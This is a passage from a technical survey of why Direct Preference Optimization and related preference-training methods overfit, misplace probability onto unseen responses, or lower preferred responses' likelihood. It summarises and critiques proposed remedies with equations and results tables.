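First, training stops after one or two passes through the data, when most margins are nowhere near infinity and the policy still resembles the reference model it started from. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) proved in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that once training includes limits such as early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the substitution that turns RLHF into DPO no longer strictly holds. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) develop the point in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* and rederive the loss so that it holds under such limits. Their result explains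 how β can still matter in practice when the exact minimum does not depend on it, but it also means that the RLHF derivation does not describe the policy that training produces.

Second, a network shares its parameters across prompts. In a set of 100 similar pairs with one label each, 80 labels might favour the more detailed answer and 20 the shorter one. If the network treats the pairs alike, the opposing labels limit the best common margin to 1.39, the same as for one pair with all 100 labels. The margins can all grow without limit only if the network learns to distinguish the 20 exceptions, so for ordinary, disputed preferences the failure depends on memorisation.

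Memorisation could explain the late declines that Barla and colleagues measured, but the Pythia runs often got worse before any pair had appeared twice. IPO has a finite target, and its win rates fell in those runs too, so an infinite target may well worsen over-optimisation but cannot be its only cause.

### Why a separate reward model may overfit less

RLHF uses the same labels and usually the same Bradley-Terry model, so its ideal reward gap is also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids the problem because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite rewards. Those rewards stay fixed while the policy trains, so the gap stays finite, and doubling β halves the change in log-odds that the gap can justify. DPO trains the reward and the policy as a single object, so the gap can keep growing for as long as training lasts.

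The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by experiment. It also covers only this failure. Gao and colleagues showed that a policy can also over-optimise a separately trained reward model.

### Remedies for noisy labels

The simplest repair is label smoothing, which treats each recorded winner as having won with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The loss on a pair becomes

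$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\text{margin}) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\text{margin})$$

and has its minimum at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.2 for ε = 0.1. The second term supplies the opposing pull that a single label lacks. Its weakness is that one value of ε applies to every pair, whether people would split evenly on it or all agree.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead adjust the loss pair by pair. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer one response. The estimate can come from several human votes, from repeated questions to a language-model judge, or from a reward model's scores. The method then assumes that $q$ is wrong in whichever direction hurts the current policy most, within a limit that the developer sets. If the policy favours the first response,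 the loss replaces $q$ with

$$\hat{p} = q - \sqrt{\kappa\, q(1-q)}$$

where κ sets the size of the allowed error, and $\hat{p}$ cannot go below zero. If the policy favours the second response, the sign changes. For example, with κ = 0.03 and $q$ = 0.8, the loss uses 0.73, and the ideal margin falls from 1.39 to 1.0. With $q$ = 0.55, the allowed range includes one half and the ideal margin is zero, so the method learns nothing from that pair. When $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the correction vanishes and the loss is ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO therefore does nothing for the single-label case unless the developer smooths the labels first.

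To test DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues trained the small model Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback after flipping different shares of the preferences. They compared DPO-PRO with ordinary DPO and with DrDPO, an earlier method that guards against errors in the whole dataset, including the prompts and responses. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, first according to a reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini, with κ = 0.03.

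| Share of preferences flipped | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% / 43.8% | 29.4% / 44.9% | 31.3% / 41.7% |
| 30% | 28.2% / 36.2% | 29.1% / 38.8% | 27.7% / 33.3% |
| 60% | 21.8% / 27.0% | 21.4% / 25.5% | 23.2% / 29.0% |

Kim and colleagues say that DPO-PRO gets higher reward model scores than its rivals at every noise level, but in their own figures it scores below both rivals at 30% noise, for all three values of κ they tried. It leads on both measures only when they flip 60% of the preferences. At that level, the labels favour the worse response more often than the better one, so any method that learns less from them will tend to look good.

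A second experiment gave larger differences. Llama 3 8B wrote scoring rules for deciding which women in a maternal health programme should receive a limited number of phone calls. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO-PRO won 64% of comparisons and DPO won 45%. With clean labels, DPO-PRO won 35% and DPO won 55%. It is odd that corrupting the labels raised DPO-PRO's win rate by almost 30 points, and the change may be largely due to chance differences between runs. Neither experiment gives a strong reason to use DPO-PRO when the labels are reasonably good.

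### Remedies for the weak KL constraint

A finite target does not restore the KL penalty of RLHF. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that the DPO loss can also be derived from a different problem, in which the KL constraint covers only the responses in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) makes a similar criticism of IPO, which sets a target for the gap between two log-ratios but can have many solutions when the dataset omits some possible responses.

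Their alternative, MPO, adds a separate term that rewards the policy for keeping its supervised fine-tuning examples probable, and needs no new samples from the policy and no reference model in memory. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on mathematics problems and on data for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. They then trained it on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, which have little to do with either, and measured what it had forgotten.

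| Test | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

DPO and IPO both lost accuracy, so a finite target alone did not protect skills outside the preference data. MPO kept nearly all of its accuracy and improved on two of the three tests. However, MPO was still training on examples for those tasks, while DPO and IPO were not. A fairer comparison would add the same examples to DPO. Jiang and colleagues also warn that repeating the fine-tuning data can cause overfitting to it.

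Hu and colleagues show that DPO and IPO share another weakness, which is that they widen gaps the reference model already has right. Suppose people prefer one response to another by two to one, and the reference model already produces them in that ratio. The log-ratios between the policy and the reference model start at zero, so the initial loss is the same as if the reference model had no preference between the two. At β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy multiplies the odds by $2^{10}$, raising them to 2,048 to one. They proved that, for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, improving the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor must also move it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already right. The proof assumes that people's preferences are equally strong on at least one prompt of each kind.

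Whether this extra widening counts as damage depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one whose odds match people's preferences, which preserves a variety of good answers. A developer who wants the most popular answer every time would welcome the widening.

Their own method, EXPO, compares the policy's probabilities directly, without log-ratios. Let $p_\theta$ be the policy's probability for the preferred response divided by its total probability for both responses, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference model. One version of the loss is

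$$\big(p_\theta - [\lambda\, p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)]\big)^2$$

With λ = 0.2 and a reference model that assigns the two responses equal probability, the target is 0.9, or odds of nine to one. Averaged over many labels, the target is a mixture of the reference model's ratio and the true preference, so the loss does not move a policy that already matches people's preferences. Another version adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference model, estimated with the reference model's samples.

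Hu and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, using Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. The benchmark has 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. After a correction for answer length, EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons, DPO 16.7%, IPO 13.3% and the starting model 4.0%. Without the correction, EXPO and DPO tied at 14.6%, so EXPO's lead over DPO depends on how answer length is treated. IPO scored below DPO on both measures, so its better-behaved optimum did not produce better answers here, though the DPO and IPO settings came from another team's tuning.

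### An error that more data cannot cure

More labels per pair would make recorded preferences less extreme, and more prompts would make memorisation harder. Neither would help with a problem that Wills and colleagues analysed. DPO predicts every preference from the difference between two scores, the responses' implicit rewards. Write $f(A,B)$ for the log-odds that people prefer A to B. If scores $s$ can reproduce the preferences, then for any three responses

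$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = (s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0$$

Wills and colleagues also proved the converse: if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses, suitable scores exist. They measure violations of this condition with the triangle-curl, which is the average of the squared sum over random triples. It is zero exactly when preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

A small violation is enough to produce errors. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C. The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are then 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1 rather than 0. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and unlimited labels, DPO's best fit predicts about 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. This ranks the responses correctly but gets the sizes of the gaps wrong. In a cycle where each response beats the next by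 two to one, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and DPO predicts 50% for every pair.

The paper divides the excess loss, the amount by which DPO's loss exceeds the lowest possible for any predictor, into three parts. The first comes from a network too limited to represent the best available scores, and a large enough network can make it arbitrarily small. The second comes from the finite number of comparisons. It shrinks with more data but may grow with a larger network. The third depends only on people's preferences and is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If the preference probabilities and the model's predictions all stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, there is also a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so neither a larger network nor more data can remove the error. When the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the upper bound is 25 times the lower one.

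This differs from the failure Gopalan and colleagues found, in which the preferences follow Bradley-Terry but the policy has too few parameters to match them. It also differs from the problem of unanimous labels. Wills and colleagues assume that no true preference is completely certain, and they clip the scores to a fixed range for their results on finite datasets, which prevents the unlimited growth that ordinary DPO allows.

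IPO avoids only part of the restriction. It does not assume Bradley-Terry, and win rates are well defined even when preferences form a cycle. But it still gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent the cycle. Its objective is to favour responses that win often on average, rather than to predict each comparison.

The size of the triangle-curl in real preference data is unknown, and Wills and colleagues leave estimating it to future work. An estimate would need repeated labels on all three pairs among the same three responses, but many preference datasets have only one label on one pair for each prompt.

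## Why a finite dataset leaves most responses unconstrained

For each prompt, one labelled pair gives DPO direct information about only two responses. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, so there are more than $10^{51}$ possible ten-token responses. The loss over the recorded pairs leaves nearly all of their probabilities unconstrained.

### Comparisons as vectors

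Rafailov and colleagues make this precise by writing DPO as a regression problem. The vector $v$ holds the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every possible response to every prompt. Comparison $i$ becomes a vector $q_i$ of the same length, with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 elsewhere. The margin is $\beta\, q_i^\top v$. Stacking these vectors as rows gives a matrix $Q$, and the loss depends on the policy only through $Qv$.

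If $Qu = 0$ for a vector $u$, replacing $v$ with $v + u$ changes no margin and so leaves the loss the same. These vectors form the null space of $Q$. For three responses and the single comparison $y_1 \succ y_2$, the matrix $Q$ is the row $(1, -1, 0)$, and its null space consists of all linear combinations of $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. The loss therefore stays the same when the entries of $v$ for $y_1$ and $y_2$ shift by the same amount, and when the entry for $y_3$ changes. These two changes are linked because probabilities must add up to 1, but the policy can still divide its probability between the compared pair and $y_3$ in any proportion.

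Under their Proposition 1, infinitely many policies that give probability to responses missing from the dataset minimise the loss if two conditions hold. The null space must contain a non-zero vector that changes only responses in the dataset, and every prompt must have at least one response that the dataset lacks. Adding such a null-space vector to one minimiser can lower the probabilities of recorded responses without changing the loss, but the probabilities then add up to less than 1. Assigning the shortfall to missing responses restores the total without changing the loss, because those responses appear in no comparison.

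Any dataset of preference pairs meets the null-space condition. Each row of $Q$ has one +1 and one −1 for the same prompt, so lowering every compared response to that prompt by the same amount changes no margin. Rafailov and colleagues consider the condition harder to meet, and offer conflicting preferences as one way to meet it. These conflicts matter instead because they give the DPO loss a finite minimum.

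### Examples with three responses

Suppose one person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody compares $y_3$ with anything. Suppose also that the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability. The average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero, which happens whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) therefore fit the data equally well. Rafailov and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1). The log-ratios are undefined there, but policies that approach it while keeping $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely, such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), all have the same minimum loss. The loss doesn't depend on what text $y_3$ contains, so $y_3$ could even be a string of random characters.

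Zeng and colleagues describe a case with no conflicting preferences. The reference model gives the responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$. The DPO loss approaches zero as the probability of $y_2$ approaches zero, so every policy of the form $(\alpha, 0, 1-\alpha)$ with $\alpha > 0$ reaches the lowest possible loss. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the policy produces $y_3$, which is not in the dataset, 99% of the time. RLHF gives (1, 0, 0), with no probability on $y_3$ because any would make the KL penalty infinite.

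IPO has the same weakness, even though its target for the gap is finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that its loss has a unique minimum if the distribution that supplied the data covers every response the reference model can generate. They also showed that the minimum may not be unique otherwise. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, but the dataset contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$. IPO then fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. If $y_1$ always wins and τ = 1, the ratio is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, and the policies (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.062, 0.038, 0.9) fit the data equally well. The correct probability for $y_3$ depends on how often it would beat the others, which the dataset doesn't record.

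Training may not find these bad solutions, even though they exist. If each response has its own adjustable score, training on a preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ raises the score of $y_1$, lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves that of $y_3$ unchanged. If the three responses start with equal probabilities, a gap of 5 between the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ gives the policy (0.92, 0.01, 0.08), so the unseen response $y_3$ becomes less likely. In a language model, however, responses share parameters, so an update meant for one pair can raise the probability of another response.

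### The tree experiment

Rafailov and colleagues built a decision problem small enough to track the probability of every outcome. The policy made three choices in a row, each among three actions, much as a language model picks one token after another, so there were 27 possible sequences. The policy was a small recurrent neural network, so the sequences shared parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on three demonstrations, then trained it on a single comparison between two of them, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

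Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data, often to just a few of them. The probability of the compared sequences could fall greatly during training. Changing β did not alter the general pattern. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but three more runs with the same settings gave noisy and differing results. Such variation would be expected if many policies fit the data equally well and chance decides which one training reaches.

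The data were deliberately scarce, and a single comparison exaggerates the problem. The experiment shows that ordinary training can reach the bad solutions, but not how much probability a large language model trained on 60,000 pairs would misplace.

### How a sampled KL penalty reaches unseen responses

RLHF constrains unseen responses through its KL penalty, which applies to whatever the policy currently generates. Suppose a response $y_3$ is missing from the preference dataset, and the reference model generates it once in a million samples but the policy now generates it half the time. Each time the policy samples $y_3$, the penalty includes a log-ratio of about 13, which pushes the probability of $y_3$ back down. The DPO loss never includes this log-ratio because it only covers responses in the dataset.

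Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this difference into a bound. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best policy under the RLHF objective satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The reference model has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so the best policy's gain in reward over the reference model must be at least as large as its KL penalty. That gain cannot exceed $2R'$. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is therefore at most 20.

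Song and colleagues proved that DPO does not bound the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model, even if the implicit reward is nearly correct on every response the reference model writes. Suppose the reward is too low by 0.1 on each of these responses. At β = 0.1, this error multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-1}$, so they add up to only 0.37. The other 63% goes to responses the reference model never writes, which makes the KL divergence infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be very large rather than infinite. They proved a similar result for IPO.

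Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. At each training step, it samples responses from the policy, uses them to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and adds that estimate to the loss with a weight λ. The method needs no labels for these responses and no reward model, but generating them slows training.

On the TL;DR summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8B Pythia model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. It raised a 1.4B model's win rate from 42.2% to 46.4%. Over five epochs of training, HyPO also kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions scored out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10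 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than full reinforcement learning, so the KL penalty probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and RLHF.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the comparisons include the responses that a given policy would write. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with a coefficient. If the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, the coefficient for a policy π is

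$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 when the policy matches the reference model, and larger values mean worse coverage. For a policy that always gives the same response, it is 1 divided by the reference model's probability of that response. If the reference model writes the response one time in 20, the coefficient is 20.

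The coefficient controls how far errors in an estimated reward $\hat r$ can grow when the policy changes. Reweighting the reference model's responses to match the policy's, and then applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|\hat r - r\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\,C^{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}$$

If the typical error on the reference model's own responses is 0.01, the average error for a policy with a coefficient of 20 is at most 0.045. For a coefficient of a million, the limit is 10, which is useless if rewards range from 0 to 1.

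Some guarantees require the data to cover every policy that training might choose. The number of comparisons needed then grows with the largest coefficient of any policy, called all-policy concentrability. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for simple linear policies, DPO and RLHF both need this coverage. Both methods favour the responses with the highest estimated reward, and these may be the responses whose estimates are most wrong.

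Other guarantees require the data to cover only a good policy. Under single-policy concentrability, the learned policy performs nearly as well as any comparison policy $\pi^*$ once the number of preference comparisons is large relative to $C^{\pi^*}$, even if the data cover everything else badly. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, so a method with this guarantee should never do much worse than its starting point. The guarantee is of little help if the reference model almost never generates the best response.

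Song and colleagues use a stricter measure, the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for any single response. They prove that DPO can guarantee a good policy only if this ratio has a limit that holds for all policies. One possible policy always writes the reference model's rarest response. If there are $10^{51}$ possible responses, the reference model gives that one a probability of at most $10^{-51}$, so the limit must be at least $10^{51}$. With a limit that large, no dataset could make the guarantee useful. DPO still often works well, because the theorem concerns the worst policy that fits the data and training usually finds a better one.

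In this theory, RLHF needs a limit only for policies within the KL bound. This limit is never larger than the one for all policies, but it can still be enormous. A policy with a KL divergence of 20 from the reference model that gives half its probability to one response could have made that response about $e^{40}$ times as likely. RLHF's theoretical advantage therefore depends on a reference model that does not give such responses extremely low probability.

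### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation happens because the data contain too little information or because algorithms use it badly. They conclude that existing algorithms could do better with the same data if they were pessimistic, which means giving lower scores to responses whose rewards are uncertain.

The KL penalty is too weak to keep the policy from favouring responses whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose the reference model generates a response once in a million times, and an estimation error puts its reward 1.4 above that of every other response. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the response's odds by $e^{14}$, about 1.2 million, and generates it 55% of the time.

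Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Let $z$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a response. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$, and χPO uses

$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

It also clips the margin to within twice the maximum reward. The formula comes from an RLHF objective with two penalties, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence. Apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence is the coefficient $C^\pi$, so the objective directly penalises poor coverage. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because the chi-squared penalty alone can make the optimal probability of a response exactly zero, where the formula linking rewards to probabilities fails.

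With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to roughly 11. The overrated response from the example would become about 12 times as likely and would still appear only about once in 80,000 samples.

The new formula does not remove the null space, since two responses with equal ratios still have a margin of zero regardless of how the remaining probability is distributed. The guarantee also requires the implicit rewards of any two responses, seen or unseen, to differ by no more than a fixed amount $V_{\max}$. This condition is much stricter for χPO than for DPO. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 90%, the response's implicit reward at β = 0.1 is 1.4 under DPO and about 90,000 under χPO. Clipping during training applies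 only to pairs in the dataset, so the condition remains an assumption for unseen responses.

Huang and colleagues further assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the reference model wrote the data and that the network can represent the optimal policy. With $n$ comparisons, the learned policy's average reward then falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

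with probability $1-\delta$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the maximum reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent. Reaching this bound requires a β suited to $C^{\pi^*}$, which nobody knows in advance. A β chosen without that knowledge gives a bound with $C^{\pi^*}$ squared. Huang and colleagues also proved that single-policy guarantees are impossible for general preferences, so the result depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

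A popular alternative adds a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO. Its known single-policy guarantees assume that any mixture of two policies the network can represent is also a policy it can represent. Language models do not satisfy this assumption, and Huang and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail without it.

### Importance weighting

In June 2025, Nguyen and colleagues proposed correcting for the mismatch between the recorded responses and those the policy would now write. They multiply the loss on each pair by

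$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

A pair counts for more if the policy has become more likely to write both responses, and for less if it has become less likely to. With log-ratios of +5 and −5, the weight is 1. With −5 and −15, the margin and the DPO loss are the same, but the weight is $e^{-20}$, about two billionths, so the pair has almost no further influence. Because a few huge weights could dominate training, the method caps them. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, which looks like a slip for the smaller.)

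The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote both responses and that the reference model and the current policy give positive probability to the same responses. Without the cap, the weighted loss then equals, on average, the DPO loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. The squared term in the loss, which resists widening the gap, also recovers the direction of the true KL penalty. This result holds the weight fixed when taking the gradient. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the recorded responses less likely. The theorem doesn't bound the quality of the final policy. Once a policy has moved away from the data, the weights are so small that the loss does little to correct it.

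Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR summaries for two epochs, using a gold reward model both to label the data and to evaluate the results. At β = 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse. Importance-weighted DPO held steady or kept improving, and its KL divergence settled at about 30. Its importance weights shrank during training, which had an effect much like early stopping. Among the earlier remedies, only χPO avoided the decline. They also compared the methods on chat data, using the Helpful and Harmless dialogues for the first column below and UltraFeedback for the other two.

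| Method | Win rate on dialogues (GPT-4) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with fine-tuning loss | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The 3-point gain on dialogues held across three random seeds. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are about the size of the sampling error, and χPO did worse than ordinary DPO on the other two tests. Despite its stronger guarantee, χPO did not reliably produce better answers, perhaps because these datasets break the assumption that the reference model wrote the responses.

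### Pessimism without knowing the source of the data

Many developers train on responses from models whose output probabilities they cannot see. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4. In February 2026, Barla and colleagues introduced PEPO, which developers can use without knowing the distribution that produced the data.

PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small set of added parameters on each, using a DPO loss that adds a small positive amount to every margin. It then combines the models by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each response and rescaling these values to sum to 1. If three models give a response probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, PEPO uses 0.01 before rescaling, leaving aside a correction for each prompt. If one model gives a response a high probability because of a quirk in its subset, the response therefore stays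 unlikely unless the other models also give it a high probability.

Computing the rescaled probabilities directly is infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible responses. PEPO can still sample from them exactly by drawing a response from one model and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that response, divided by the probability the sampled model gives it. In the example, a response drawn from the model that gave it 0.6 would be accepted less than 2% of the time, so sampling is slow when the models disagree. A faster approximation takes the minimum across models for each token instead of for the whole response.

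The guarantee depends only on the coverage of $\pi^*$ and does not require β to be tuned to it. But it applies to a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response, and the number of comparisons required grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. For a language model, that number is astronomically large. The theorem also requires more than 80 models for 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses to each and 95% confidence, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three.

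In those experiments, with enough models, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, while DPO's declined late in training. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with each method at its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO, token by token | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

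PEPO leads χPO by about 5 points, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6. Using more models than necessary lowered the win rate on the two 7B models, because each model learned from less data. PEPO also has to run all its models to generate text, and it does not produce a single network that a developer could train further. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any method like DPO can offer a single-policy guarantee for general networks when the source of the data is unknown.

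## Why training can make preferred responses less likely

DPO training often lowers its loss by making both the preferred and rejected responses less likely, with the rejected response falling further. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, over 1,000 epochs of training on 100 preference pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The table gives the average log-probability of a whole response.

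| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap grows elevenfold, but a typical preferred response ends up more than $10^{26}$ times less likely than it was after the first epoch. Hardly anyone trains for that long, but the decline also occurs in other models. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the probability of preferred responses under Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct rose at first and then fell.

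Each DPO update includes a term that raises the probability of the preferred response, so when that probability falls, something else in the update must outweigh this term. One explanation involves the function that produces the model's probabilities, and another involves the vectors the network uses to represent text.

### The squeezing effect

At each position, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed what happens to the other tokens when training pushes one token down. If the step has size η and the target is token $k$, the logits change by

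$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

The target token's logit falls. Every other logit rises in proportion to the probability its token already had, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a token whose logit rises only slightly can still become less likely. Here is one step of size 1 on an invented vocabulary of four tokens.

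| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.10. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, although neither was labelled as worse. A second identical step raises A to 0.89 and leaves B at 0.08 and C at 0.03. Pushing down A instead frees 0.10, and B, C and D all gain, though D's gain is too small to show in the table.

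For a small step, token $i$ gains exactly when $p_i + p_k > \sum_j p_j^2$. The sum of squares here is 0.54, so when D is the target, a token needs a probability above 0.53 to gain, and only A has one. When A is the target, every other token gains. A more peaked distribution has a larger sum of squares, so fewer tokens meet the condition, and pretrained language models often have very peaked distributions.

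Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is a particular problem for off-policy data, where people or another model produced the rejected response. Such a response probably contains tokens that are already unlikely under the current policy, like D. Pushing them down takes probability from most alternatives, including good ones, and gives it to whichever tokens were already most likely. The push doesn't fade as the rejected token becomes less likely, because $1 - p_k$ stays close to 1. In DPO it weakens only as the margin grows. A rejected response sampled from the policy is more likely to contain tokens like A, so pushing it down does less harm.

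### Where the probability went

To see whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Each training set had 5,000 pairs from either the Helpful and Harmless dialogues or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses and of several others not used in training, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the two responses and random English sentences.

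Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised their probability throughout. Under DPO, none of the tracked responses became more likely. The probability of the preferred response fell more slowly than that of its rephrasings, while the probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of its rephrasings. Rephrasings of the preferred response also declined more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one. DPO's effects on the two responses therefore carried over to similar text in the expected directions, but on top of a general decline in probability.

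The missing probability went to the tokens that were already most likely under the policy, making its distribution sharper. Ren and Sutherland fed the policy the preferred response and, at each position, recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens need not form a good or even coherent answer, because each is predicted separately from the preceding text of the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

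They also found that the decline was worse when supervised fine-tuning before DPO lasted longer. That fits the theory, since more fine-tuning usually makes a model's predictions more peaked.

One remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before running DPO as usual, so that the rejected responses are no longer improbable when DPO begins to push them down. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as making the rejected responses more on-policy. With this change, the log-probability of the model's favourite tokens dropped sharply at the start of DPO, and the other tracked responses declined more slowly than under the ordinary procedure. The table gives the share of comparisons that the new procedure won against the ordinary one, after equal amounts of DPO.

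| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra training on rejected responses made the model slightly worse, as expected. ChatGPT rated it ahead after two epochs, but Claude 3 rated it clearly ahead only after four. The two judges' scores differ by 9 to 14 points once DPO has begun, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The procedure also makes sense only if the rejected responses are reasonable answers, since nobody would want to fine-tune a model on dangerous instructions just to lower their probability more smoothly afterwards.

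### Why squeezing is not enough

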